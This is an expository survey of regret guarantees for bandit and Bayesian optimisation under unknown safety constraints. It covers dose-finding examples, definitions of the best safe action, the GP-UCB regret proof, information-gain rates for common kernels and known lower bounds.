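# Sub-linear regret in bandit optimisation under unknown safety constraints: what can be guaranteed, and on what assumptions

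## Bandit optimisation with an unknown safety limit

In bandit optimisation, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose payoffs it can discover only by trying them. It must balance earning payoffs against gathering information, because the action that looks best so far may not be the one most worth learning about. In the safe version of the problem, some actions also cause harm, and the learner must avoid them while it is still learning, without knowing in advance which they are. This problem arises in drug trials and robot control. Theorists ask whether such a learner can still do as well, averaged over a long run, as someone who knew the best safe action from the start.

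### One dose per patient

In a dose-finding trial for a new drug, patients arrive one at a time. For each patient, a doctor (the learner) picks a dose $x$ from a list of candidates, then records how well the drug worked and how well the patient tolerated it. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) motivates the problem with a similar trial. It sets an upper limit on toxicity. Reversing the sign gives a lower limit on tolerance, which follows the convention of several earlier papers.

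In symbols, the payoff function $f(x)$ is the drug's average efficacy at dose $x$, and the constraint function $g(x)$ is its average tolerance score. The learner knows neither. In round $t$ it chooses $x_t$ and observes

$$y_t = f(x_t) + \eta_t, \qquad z_t = g(x_t) + n_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ and $n_t$ are random noise with mean zero. A dose is safe when $g(x) \ge h$, and the learner does know the threshold $h$. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, set up the problem in this form.

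Safety here is defined by the average response. Because $z_t$ contains noise, a patient may react badly to a dose whose $g(x)$ lies well above $h$, and this does not count as a violation. An unsafe dose likewise remains unsafe even if one reading is good. Any protection for each individual patient has to be built into $h$ or the definition of $g$.

The learner also needs a safe action to start with, because without information about $g$, even the first dose could be unsafe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) therefore assumes a seed set $S_0$ of actions already known to be safe, such as low doses cleared in an earlier study.

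Every-round safety requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $g(x_t) \ge h$ holds in every round. The failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire run, so with $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 patients, there is at most a 5% chance that the trial contains any unsafe dose. A rule that tolerated a 5% chance per patient could produce about fifty unsafe doses. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the engineering side of the field, still states the problem in the strict way, with no violation in any iteration. Some authors use a weaker requirement that only limits the total violation over the long run.

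### Cumulative and simple regret

Let $x^*$ be the best safe action. Choosing $x_t$ instead costs $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, the regret of round $t$, and the cumulative regret is the sum of these costs:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( f(x^*) - f(x_t) \bigr).$$

Regret is sub-linear when $R_T/T \to 0$, so that the average loss per round vanishes. An algorithm with this property is called "no-regret", although its total regret may still grow without limit. Simple regret is $f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}_T)$, where $\hat{x}_T$ is the single action the learner recommends at the end. It does not include losses from the rounds before that recommendation.

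The two can differ completely. Suppose the best safe dose has efficacy 40 and a low test dose has efficacy 20. Two doctors have identified the best dose and would recommend it. The first keeps giving every second patient the test dose to refine her estimates. The second gives it only to patients whose numbers are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on).

| Patients treated | Simple regret of either doctor | Cumulative regret, test dose for every second patient | Average per patient | Cumulative regret, test dose at square numbers | Average per patient |
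|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.02 |

The first doctor's recommendation is perfect, but her cumulative regret is linear. Losalka and Scarlett note that low simple regret in a trial means finding the right dose, while low cumulative regret means the participants benefit too.

A sub-linear bound on cumulative regret does imply convergence. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, point out that the best of the first $T$ actions is at least as good as their average. A learner who cannot tell which of its past actions was best can recommend one of them uniformly at random. Its expected simple regret is then exactly $R_T/T$, which tends to zero when $R_T$ is sub-linear.

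Low cumulative regret does not bring the fastest convergence, however. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the smaller the bound on cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret must be. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states that simple regret after $n$ rounds is at least $\exp(-C R_n)$, where $R_n$ is the cumulative regret and $C > 0$ is a constant. If cumulative regret grows only like $\log n$, simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of $n$, whereas testing all the actions uniformly makes it shrink exponentially. Even without safety constraints, therefore, finding a good action and earning well during the search require different algorithms.

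### Three meanings of "best safe action"

Both kinds of regret depend on $x^*$, and papers that make similar-sounding claims define it differently. One of the definitions rests on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on steepness. The function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L \, d(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two actions. If tolerance can change by at most 16 points per milligram, a dose that scores 90 guarantees at least 74 one milligram away.

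Suppose the true values in the trial are as follows, with threshold $h = 50$. The learner sees none of these numbers directly and starts with 1 mg as its only seed.

| Dose (mg) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy $f$ | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 61 | 66 | 70 | 73 |
| Tolerance $g$ | 90 | 84 | 76 | 64 | 48 | 44 | 58 | 60 | 52 | 40 |

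Tolerance drops below the threshold at 5 and 6 mg, recovers, and then declines again. The recovery is contrived for a single drug, since toxicity in many classes of drug only rises with the dose. It is more plausible if the ten columns represent ten drug combinations or ten machine settings.

**The best truly safe action** maximises $f$ among all doses with $g(x) \ge 50$. Here it is 9 mg, with efficacy 70. Losalka and Scarlett measure regret against this action, as do Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019).

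**The best action with a safety margin** must exceed the threshold by at least some $\epsilon > 0$, so $g(x) \ge h + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 5$, the 9 mg dose is excluded and the benchmark becomes 8 mg, with efficacy 66. Amani and colleagues (2020) use this benchmark because noisy readings determine $g$ only to within some error, and we could certify a dose exactly on the threshold only if we knew $g$ without error.

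**The best reachable action** also takes account of where the learner starts. Sui and colleagues ask which actions a learner could ever show to be safe if it measured to accuracy $\epsilon$ and knew only the Lipschitz constant. One step of expansion from a set $S$ gives

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : \text{some } x' \in S \text{ has } g(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\},$$

and repeating the step until nothing changes gives the reachable safe set. (In their paper the payoff doubles as the constraint, so $f$ stands where $g$ does here.) With $L = 16$, the seed at 1 mg clears 2 and 3 mg, because $90 - 5 - 32 = 53$. The 3 mg dose clears 4 mg, because $76 - 5 - 16 = 55$. From 4 mg the sum comes to 43, and expansion stops. The safe doses beyond the dip are out of reach, and the benchmark is 4 mg, with efficacy 40.

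A doctor who settles on 4 mg for 1,000 patients has a regret of 0 against the reachable benchmark, 26,000 against the one with a margin and 30,000 against the best truly safe dose. Against the last two, regret grows linearly with the number of patients. Even the small gap between 8 and 9 mg adds up to 4,000 over the same run, so a theorem that guarantees sub-linear regret against a benchmark with a fixed margin still allows linear regret against the best truly safe dose.

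The reachable benchmark is the least demanding, and it gets easier to meet as the learner's prior knowledge gets worse. Adding 8 mg to the seed set raises the benchmark from 40 to 66, while replacing $L = 16$ with a cautious overestimate of 30 stops expansion at 2 mg and lowers the benchmark to 20. Sui and colleagues defend this benchmark by observing that no algorithm limited to accuracy $\epsilon$ could establish that any point outside the reachable set is safe, so the global optimum is not a fair target. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) likewise guarantees only the best point reachable from the initial safe region.

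Each benchmark is normally no higher than the one before it, because every action that the expansion step adds meets the threshold with a margin of at least $\epsilon$. The exception is a seed action within $\epsilon$ of the threshold. Regret against the weaker benchmarks can also be negative. Sui and colleagues ran an algorithm that ignored the safety limit, and its regret was negative because it found actions better than the reachable maximum.

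### Gaussian processes

Readings at some doses carry no information about the others unless the learner assumes that similar doses behave alike. Lipschitz continuity is a blunt assumption of this kind. A Gaussian process (GP) is a more detailed one: a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the values at any finite set of actions have a joint normal distribution. Its main ingredient is the kernel $k(x,x')$, which Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe as encoding the similarity between two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

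$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

written here for one dimension and with the prior variance set to 1. The length-scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. This kernel presumes very smooth functions; the Matérn family of kernels has an extra parameter $\nu$ that admits rougher ones.

After $t$ readings $\mathbf{y}_t$ at $x_1, \dots, x_t$, and with a prior mean of zero, the GP has a new mean and a new variance at every action:

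$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top} (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^{\top} (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each past action, the matrix $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds those between pairs of past actions, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The posterior mean $\mu_t(x)$ is a weighted sum of the readings, with more weight on actions similar to $x$. The posterior standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ measures the remaining uncertainty at $x$. For a fixed kernel, it depends on which actions the learner has tried but not on the readings. The learner keeps one such model for $f$ and another for $g$, which has its own kernel and uses the readings $z_t$.

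For example, suppose tolerance is scaled to have prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $\ell$ is 2 mg, the noise variance is 0.25, and a patient on 2 mg scores $+1$. The posterior mean at 2 mg is then 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.45. At 3 mg, the mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.61. At 8 mg, they are 0.01 and 1.00, almost the same as the prior, because tolerance at 8 mg is almost uncorrelated with tolerance at 2 mg under this kernel. If $\ell$ is 1 mg instead, the same reading gives a mean of only 0.49 at 3 mg, with a standard deviation of 0.84.

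A safe learner may take an action if the posterior mean of $g$, minus a suitable multiple of the standard deviation, is at least $h$. The actions that pass this test form the certified safe set. The length-scale therefore determines how far from a tested dose the learner can certify other doses after a good result. If it is too long, the learner certifies doses on evidence that is barely relevant to them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* warns that safety depends heavily on such settings, and mentions violations that researchers reported in 2019 after choosing them wrongly.

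Some theorems assume that $f$ and $g$ are random draws from the GP. Others treat $f$ and $g$ as fixed functions and assume a bound $B$ on their norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions defined by the kernel. This norm measures how complicated a function is relative to the kernel. Theorems of this second kind use the GP formulas only for calculation.

### From unconstrained bandits to safe regret bounds

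Srinivas and colleagues proved the first sub-linear regret bounds for GP optimisation, without safety constraints, in a 2010 conference paper. Their algorithm, GP-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), takes the action that maximises $\mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, where $\beta_t$ sets the width of the confidence interval, so it favours actions whose predicted reward is high or uncertain. With the squared exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, the bound grows like $\sqrt{T (\log T)^{d+1}}$, up to further logarithmic factors. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) tightens the analysis of the same algorithm for functions drawn from a GP. The bound becomes $O(\sqrt{T \ln^2 T})$ for the squared exponential kernel and, apart from logarithmic factors, $\sqrt{T}$ for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels.

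GP-UCB has no safety constraint, and it favours actions whose outcomes are uncertain, such as an untried high dose. Sui and colleagues demonstrated the problem with film ratings. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, GP-UCB proposed a film that the user rated below the safety threshold within four recommendations.

"Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes" (Sui et al., 2015) requires the learner to choose a safe action in every round. One application was electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where bad settings are often painful. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, expands a seed set of safe actions step by step and, after a bounded number of rounds, identifies an action within $\epsilon$ of the reachable maximum. This guarantee is about simple regret, and the regret curve in the experiments also tracks the best action so far, so a learner could score well on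 it while choosing poor actions in most rounds.

Work on cumulative regret resumed in 2019, when Amani and colleagues studied the linear case. One unknown vector determines both the loss and the constraint, and the learner never observes the constraint value. Their algorithm has a regret bound of about $\sqrt{T}$ if the best safe action lies strictly inside the limit and the learner knows by how much. If that action lies exactly on the limit, the bound worsens to about $T^{2/3}$.

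A year later Amani and colleagues moved from linear functions to GPs for both payoff and constraint, and claimed "the first sub-linear regret bounds for this problem". The learner samples at random from the seed set until it can certify a large enough region, then runs GP-UCB inside that region. The result depends on the benchmark with a margin and on a seed set rich enough for the learner to infer $g$ elsewhere from its samples. This seed set requirement is much stronger than SafeOpt's, which is a single safe action.

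In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) use a more general theory of sequential prediction to bound regret against the best safe action in hindsight. Their bound depends partly on a new measure of how hard it is to learn safely, and a lower bound shows that some such term is necessary. For linear constraints, they obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

There was less progress outside the linear case. In the same year, Losalka and Scarlett described low cumulative regret in safe settings as still "relatively unexplored", and judged the 2020 method suitable only for finite-dimensional or extremely smooth kernels. They attribute the difficulty to expansion, which may force the learner to sample many actions that are far from optimal. In the dose trial, a doctor who wants to certify 4 mg as safe has to gather evidence at 3 mg and below, and every patient she treats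 at those doses loses at least ten points of efficacy.

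## How confidence bounds produce sub-linear regret

Proofs of regret bounds for safe GP optimisation mostly build on the one that Srinivas and colleagues gave for GP-UCB, where the learner may take any action. In round $t$ the algorithm takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound,

$$U_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

If an action's upper confidence bound is high only because there are few readings nearby, trying the action either reveals a good payoff or removes the uncertainty that raised the bound.

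### The proof

Suppose the action set $D$ is finite, with $|D|$ members, and the payoff function $f$ is drawn from a GP whose kernel the learner knows and whose prior variance is at most 1. The noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. All logarithms are natural.

The proof first needs intervals that contain $f$. Fix a round $t$ and an action $x$. Given the readings so far, $f(x)$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. A normal variable lands more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$, so $f(x)$ lies outside $\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta_t/2}$. The proof needs the intervals to hold for all actions in all rounds at once. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is $\sum_t |D|\,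 e^{-\beta_t/2}$. With

$$\beta_t = 2 \log\left(\frac{|D|\, t^2 \pi^2}{6\delta}\right),$$

the term for round $t$ equals $6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$. Since $\sum_t 1/t^2 = \pi^2/6$, the terms add up to $\delta$. Covering more actions is cheap: twice as many actions add only $2 \log 2 \approx 1.4$ to $\beta_t$.

Now suppose all the intervals hold. The best action $x^*$ is one of the candidates, and the learner took the candidate with the highest upper bound, so

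$$f(x^*) \le U_t(x^*) \le U_t(x_t).$$

The learner does not know which action is $x^*$, but the inequality holds anyway. The interval at $x_t$ also limits how low the payoff there can be: $f(x_t) \ge \mu_{t-1}(x_t) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. Subtracting the two gives the regret $r_t$ of round $t$:

$$r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

The right-hand side is the full width of the confidence interval at the chosen action. The algorithm can therefore choose a poor action only while that action's interval is at least as wide as its regret, and the interval narrows each time the action is chosen.

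It remains to add up the widths, and for this Srinivas and colleagues use information theory. The information gain from $T$ readings is the reduction in uncertainty about $f$ that they bring, measured as entropy. Each reading contributes according to how uncertain its outcome was beforehand, which gives

$$I_T = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\left(1 + \sigma^{-2} \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\right).$$

Let $\gamma_T$ be the largest value that $I_T$ can take for any choice of $T$ actions. The variances in this formula are the ones that appear, squared and scaled, in the regret bound. To remove the logarithm, note that $\log(1+s)/s$ falls as $s$ grows. The ratio $s = \sigma^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)$ never exceeds $\sigma^{-2}$, because the posterior variance never exceeds the prior variance of 1. Hence

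$$\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t) \le \frac{1}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})} \log\left(1 + \sigma^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\right).$$

Since $\beta_t$ increases with $t$, we can replace it by $\beta_T$ in every round. The squared regrets then satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2 \le 4\beta_T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t) \le C_1 \beta_T \gamma_T, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $R_T^2 \le T \sum_t r_t^2$, and so, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

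$$R_T \le \sqrt{C_1\, T\, \beta_T\, \gamma_T} \quad \text{for every } T.$$

Regret is sub-linear if $\beta_T \gamma_T / T$ tends to zero. Here $\beta_T$ grows only like $\log T$, so everything depends on $\gamma_T$.

Two extreme cases show what $\gamma_T$ measures. If the learner takes the same action $T$ times, the information gain is $\frac{1}{2}\log(1 + \sigma^{-2}T)$, because each reading adds less information than the last. If it tries a new action every round and the actions are unrelated, no reading helps to predict the next, and the gain is $\frac{T}{2}\log(1+\sigma^{-2})$. This is linear in $T$, so the regret bound is no longer sub-linear. A kernel keeps $\gamma_T$ small by relating the actions to one another, so the learner can eventually predict even untried actions fairly well from earlier readings.

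A continuous range of actions needs a further argument, because a union bound over infinitely many actions gives no useful bound. For the analysis only, Srinivas and colleagues lay a grid over the range and make it finer every round. They show that rounding to the grid adds at most $1/t^2$ to the regret in round $t$, and less than 2 in total. In $d$ dimensions, the grid adds a term of order $d \log t$ to $\beta_t$. The argument requires that draws from the GP are not too steep, which holds for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with $\nu > 2$. It fails for the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$, because its draws are as jagged as Brownian motion.

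### The bound in numbers

Suppose there are 100 actions, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, and the total failure probability is $\delta = 0.01$. A safe learner also needs intervals for the constraint function $g$, so we split $\delta$ equally between the objective and $g$, which gives each 0.005. Then $C_1 = 8/\log(101) \approx 1.73$ and $\beta_t = 2\log\bigl(100\, t^2 \pi^2 / 0.03\bigr)$. The values of $\gamma_T$ below are illustrative and do not come from a particular kernel.

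| Rounds $T$ | $\gamma_T$ (assumed) | $\beta_T$ | Multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_T}$ | Bound on $R_T$ | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 45.7 | 6.8 | 890 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 30 | 64.1 | 8.0 | 12,900 | 0.26 |

With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound per round falls by a factor of about seven. It would fall by a factor of ten if $\beta_T$ and $\gamma_T$ were constant, but both grow. Including $g$ means halving $\delta$, which raises the bound after 500 rounds by less than 2%.

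Regret here is measured in prior standard deviations of $f$, so a bound of 1.78 per round is weak. A learner who picked one action at random and kept playing it might do about as well. The multipliers are also conservative. In experiments with synthetic functions, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing $\beta_t$ by five. Using the smaller value for $f$ risks only some payoff, but using it for $g$ means the safety proof no longer applies.

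### Two meanings of "smooth"

The first step of the proof assumed that $f$ is a draw from the GP. Under this Bayesian assumption, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of both $f$ and the noise, but it is not guaranteed for any particular function.

The other assumption treats $f$ as fixed and unknown, and requires that its norm in the RKHS of the kernel be at most a known number $B$. Only the noise is random. For the linear kernel $k(x,x') = x^{\top}x'$, the functions have the form $f(x) = \theta^{\top}x$ and the norm is the length of $\theta$. In general, the norm limits how fast a function can change:

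$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le B \sqrt{k(x,x) - 2k(x,x') + k(x',x')}.$$

For the squared exponential kernel with length-scale $\ell$, the square root is at most the distance between the actions divided by $\ell$. A function whose norm is at most $B$ is therefore Lipschitz continuous with constant $B/\ell$. With $B = 3$ and $\ell = 2$ mg, the function changes by at most 1.5 units per milligram.

A fixed function has no posterior distribution, so the interval needs another justification. The standard one comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. They assume sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f(x)$ then lies within

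$$\left(B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\right)}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(x)$$

of the posterior mean, in all rounds and for all actions, even infinitely many. (They call the expression in the large brackets $\beta_t$. It takes the place of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ in the notation used above. In computing $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, they also replace $\sigma^2$ by a number slightly above 1.)

The term $B$ covers the error that would remain without noise, since the posterior mean pulls every estimate towards zero. The other term covers the noise, and it contains $\gamma_{t-1}$ because the learner chooses its later actions in response to earlier noise. After a lucky reading, for example, the learner tends to return to the same neighbourhood, so the errors at the actions it has tried are not an independent sample. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove an inequality that holds however the learner uses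 past readings to choose actions, and its allowance for noise grows with the information gain. The Bayesian proof avoids this problem because the past actions are fixed once we condition on the readings.

Srinivas and colleagues had used a much larger multiplier for this setting. For noise bounded by 1, it was $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\gamma_{t-1}\log^3(t/\delta)}$. With $\gamma_{t-1} = 20$, $t = 500$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to about 2,760 for any moderate $B$, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives $B + 7.2$. With the older intervals, a safe learner would need an enormous number of readings before the lower bound on $g$ cleared any threshold. Chowdhury and Gopalan also ran both versions for 30,000 rounds on 25 random functions from the RKHS, and the narrower intervals led to markedly lower regret.

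Both assumptions use the same kernel, and it is natural to think that one is a stricter form of the other. In fact, for kernels with infinitely many dimensions, a draw from the GP almost surely lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel. To see why, decompose the kernel into eigenfunctions $\phi_n$ with eigenvalues $\mu_n$, which shrink as $n$ grows. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, write the RKHS as the set of functions

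$$f = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \theta_n \sqrt{\mu_n}\,\phi_n \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \theta_n^2 < \infty,$$

and the second sum is the squared norm. A draw from the GP has the same form, but its coefficients $\theta_n$ are independent standard normal variables. Each $\theta_n^2$ has mean 1, so the first $N$ of them add up to roughly $N$, and the sum diverges. The draw itself is still a perfectly good function, because the factors $\sqrt{\mu_n}$ damp the high-frequency terms, but it is rougher than anything in the RKHS.

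The RKHS has probability zero under the GP, so a theorem about functions with norm at most $B$ does not cover typical draws from the GP, and a Bayesian theorem could in principle fail for every function in the RKHS. Srinivas and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for each case and point out that neither theorem covers the other case.

The conflict disappears when the sum is finite. A random linear function in $d$ dimensions has a finite norm, though no fixed $B$ bounds it with certainty. The same is true of a random function on a finite list of actions with an invertible kernel matrix. For a draw on our 100 actions, the squared norm averages 100, so a learner would need a $B$ of about 10 or more to cover most draws.

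The Bayesian multiplier also requires the learner to know the right kernel and noise variance in advance, while the other requires the kernel, $R$ and $B$. Srinivas and colleagues note that when only payoff matters, a learner that doesn't know $B$ can guess a value and keep doubling it. With a safety constraint, a guess that is too low may lead the learner to certify unsafe actions before it corrects the guess.

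### How fast the information gain grows

The eigenvalues $\mu_n$ determine how fast $\gamma_T$ grows. Roughly, $T$ readings are enough to distinguish the $n$-th eigenfunction from the noise if $T\mu_n$ is larger than about 1, and each such eigenfunction contributes information of order $\log T$. Counting these eigenfunctions gives the right rates for the three standard kernels.

- A linear kernel in $d$ dimensions has only $d$ eigenfunctions, so $\gamma_T$ is of order $d \log T$.
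- The eigenvalues of the squared exponential kernel fall roughly like $\exp(-c\,n^{1/d})$ for some constant $c$. About $(\log T)^d$ of them exceed $1/T$, and $\gamma_T$ is of order $(\log T)^{d+1}$.
- For a Matérn kernel they fall only like $n^{-(2\nu+d)/d}$. About $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ of them exceed $1/T$, so $\gamma_T$ grows like that power of $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first two rates in 2009, but their bound for Matérn kernels was much larger, of order $T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}\log T$. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, reduced it to the rate in the list, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. They point out that this improves any regret bound stated in terms of $\gamma_T$, including those for problems with safety constraints.

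Under the RKHS assumption, a slow enough $\gamma_T$ matters even more, because it enters the bound twice. It appears once in the sum of the widths, as $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, and once more in the multiplier, which grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound is therefore of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$, apart from a smaller term $B\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. It is sub-linear only if $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For Matérn kernels with the newer rate, this means

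$$\frac{d}{2\nu+d} < \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \nu > \frac{d}{2}.$$

Under the 2009 rate, the regret bound is sub-linear only if $\nu > d(d+1)/2$. Chowdhury and Gopalan used $\nu = 5/2$ in their Matérn experiments. With that value, the old rate gives a sub-linear bound only in one dimension, while the newer rate does so in up to four. Neither rate gives a sub-linear bound for a robot controller with six parameters.

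For over a decade nobody knew whether GP-UCB really fails in such cases or whether the proof was too crude. Whitehouse and colleagues settled this by changing one number, the regularisation parameter $\rho$ that stands where the noise variance $\sigma^2$ does in the posterior formulas. A larger $\rho$ makes the learner trust each reading less. This lowers the information gain, because the learner no longer tries to resolve eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, but it raises the error from pulling estimates towards zero. Up to constants, their regret bound is a product whose second factor has one term for each effect:

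$$\sqrt{T\,\gamma_T(\rho)}\,\Bigl(\sqrt{\gamma_T(\rho)} + \sqrt{\rho}\Bigr).$$

For Matérn kernels, $\gamma_T(\rho)$ grows like $(T/\rho)^{d/(2\nu+d)}$. Earlier authors kept $\rho$ constant. If $\rho$ instead grows like $T^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$, $\gamma_T(\rho)$ grows at the same rate and the two terms balance. Regret is then of order $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This exponent is always below 1, so the restriction on $\nu$ is no longer needed. The best $\rho$ depends on the number of rounds, but the learner can start with a short horizon and restart with a longer one each time it reaches the end.

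The exponents of $T$ for $\nu = 5/2$ show the size of each improvement. The last column gives a limit, explained below, that no algorithm can beat.

| Dimension $d$ | $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ with the 2009 rate | $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ with the 2020 rate | Tuned regularisation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
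| 5 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If the exponent of $T$ in the regret bound is 1 or more, the theorem does not guarantee sub-linear regret. Even an exponent of 0.90 gives a weak guarantee in practice, because the bound on average regret then shrinks like $T^{-0.1}$, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

### How good can the rates get?

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher proved lower bounds on regret in 2017 for functions with bounded RKHS norm. Vakili and colleagues state these bounds, up to constants, as $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$ for Matérn kernels and $\sqrt{T}(\log T)^{d/2}$ for the squared exponential kernel. The corresponding lower bound for linear functions is $d\sqrt{T}$, which Chowdhury and Gopalan's algorithm matches up to logarithmic factors. These bounds also apply to safe learners in the worst case, because a problem is unconstrained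 if the learner knows from the start that every action is safe.

More complicated algorithms come close to the limits for the other kernels as well, with regret of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, without the second factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. The oldest of these is SupKernelUCB, from 2013, which works in batches. Within a batch, the learner chooses actions without using the payoffs it observes. The noise is then independent of the choice of actions, so the intervals do not need the extra allowance for $\gamma_T$. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) obtains the same rate for a finite set of actions with a method closer to GP-UCB. One of the method's two multipliers is $B$ plus the square root of a logarithm, without the information gain. According to *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026), order $\log\log T$ batches are enough for near-optimal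 regret, which would suit a trial that treats patients in a few large groups.

Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that plain GP-UCB cannot match this. It estimates the entire function in the RKHS norm, which is harder than finding the maximum. Tor Lattimore also showed in 2023 that the kind of inequality behind its intervals cannot be improved in general. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes a different route, in which algorithms that rely only on the function's smoothness, without a GP for the whole range, reach the optimal Matérn rate for every $\nu > 0$. Researchers are still working on the powers of the logarithm for the squared exponential kernel. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) addresses these powers for actions on a sphere, and treats the Matérn case as solved up to logarithmic factors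 that do not depend on the dimension.

Under the Bayesian assumption, regret can be much lower. Iwazaki noticed that the classic proof gives a looser bound than necessary because it replaces the information the learner actually gains with the maximum $\gamma_T$. To gain the maximum, the learner would have to spread its actions over the whole range, but GP-UCB soon concentrates near the best action, where each reading adds little information. In a one-dimensional simulation, its information gain after about 30 rounds grew almost as slowly as if it had repeated a single action. Accounting for this brings his bound down to about $\sqrt{T}$, though for Matérn kernels the proof requires $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$. For $\nu = 5/2$, that condition allows only one dimension. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxes it to $\nu > 2$, in any dimension. The paper mainly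 studies an algorithm that picks actions by sampling functions from the posterior, but its key lemma also applies to GP-UCB.

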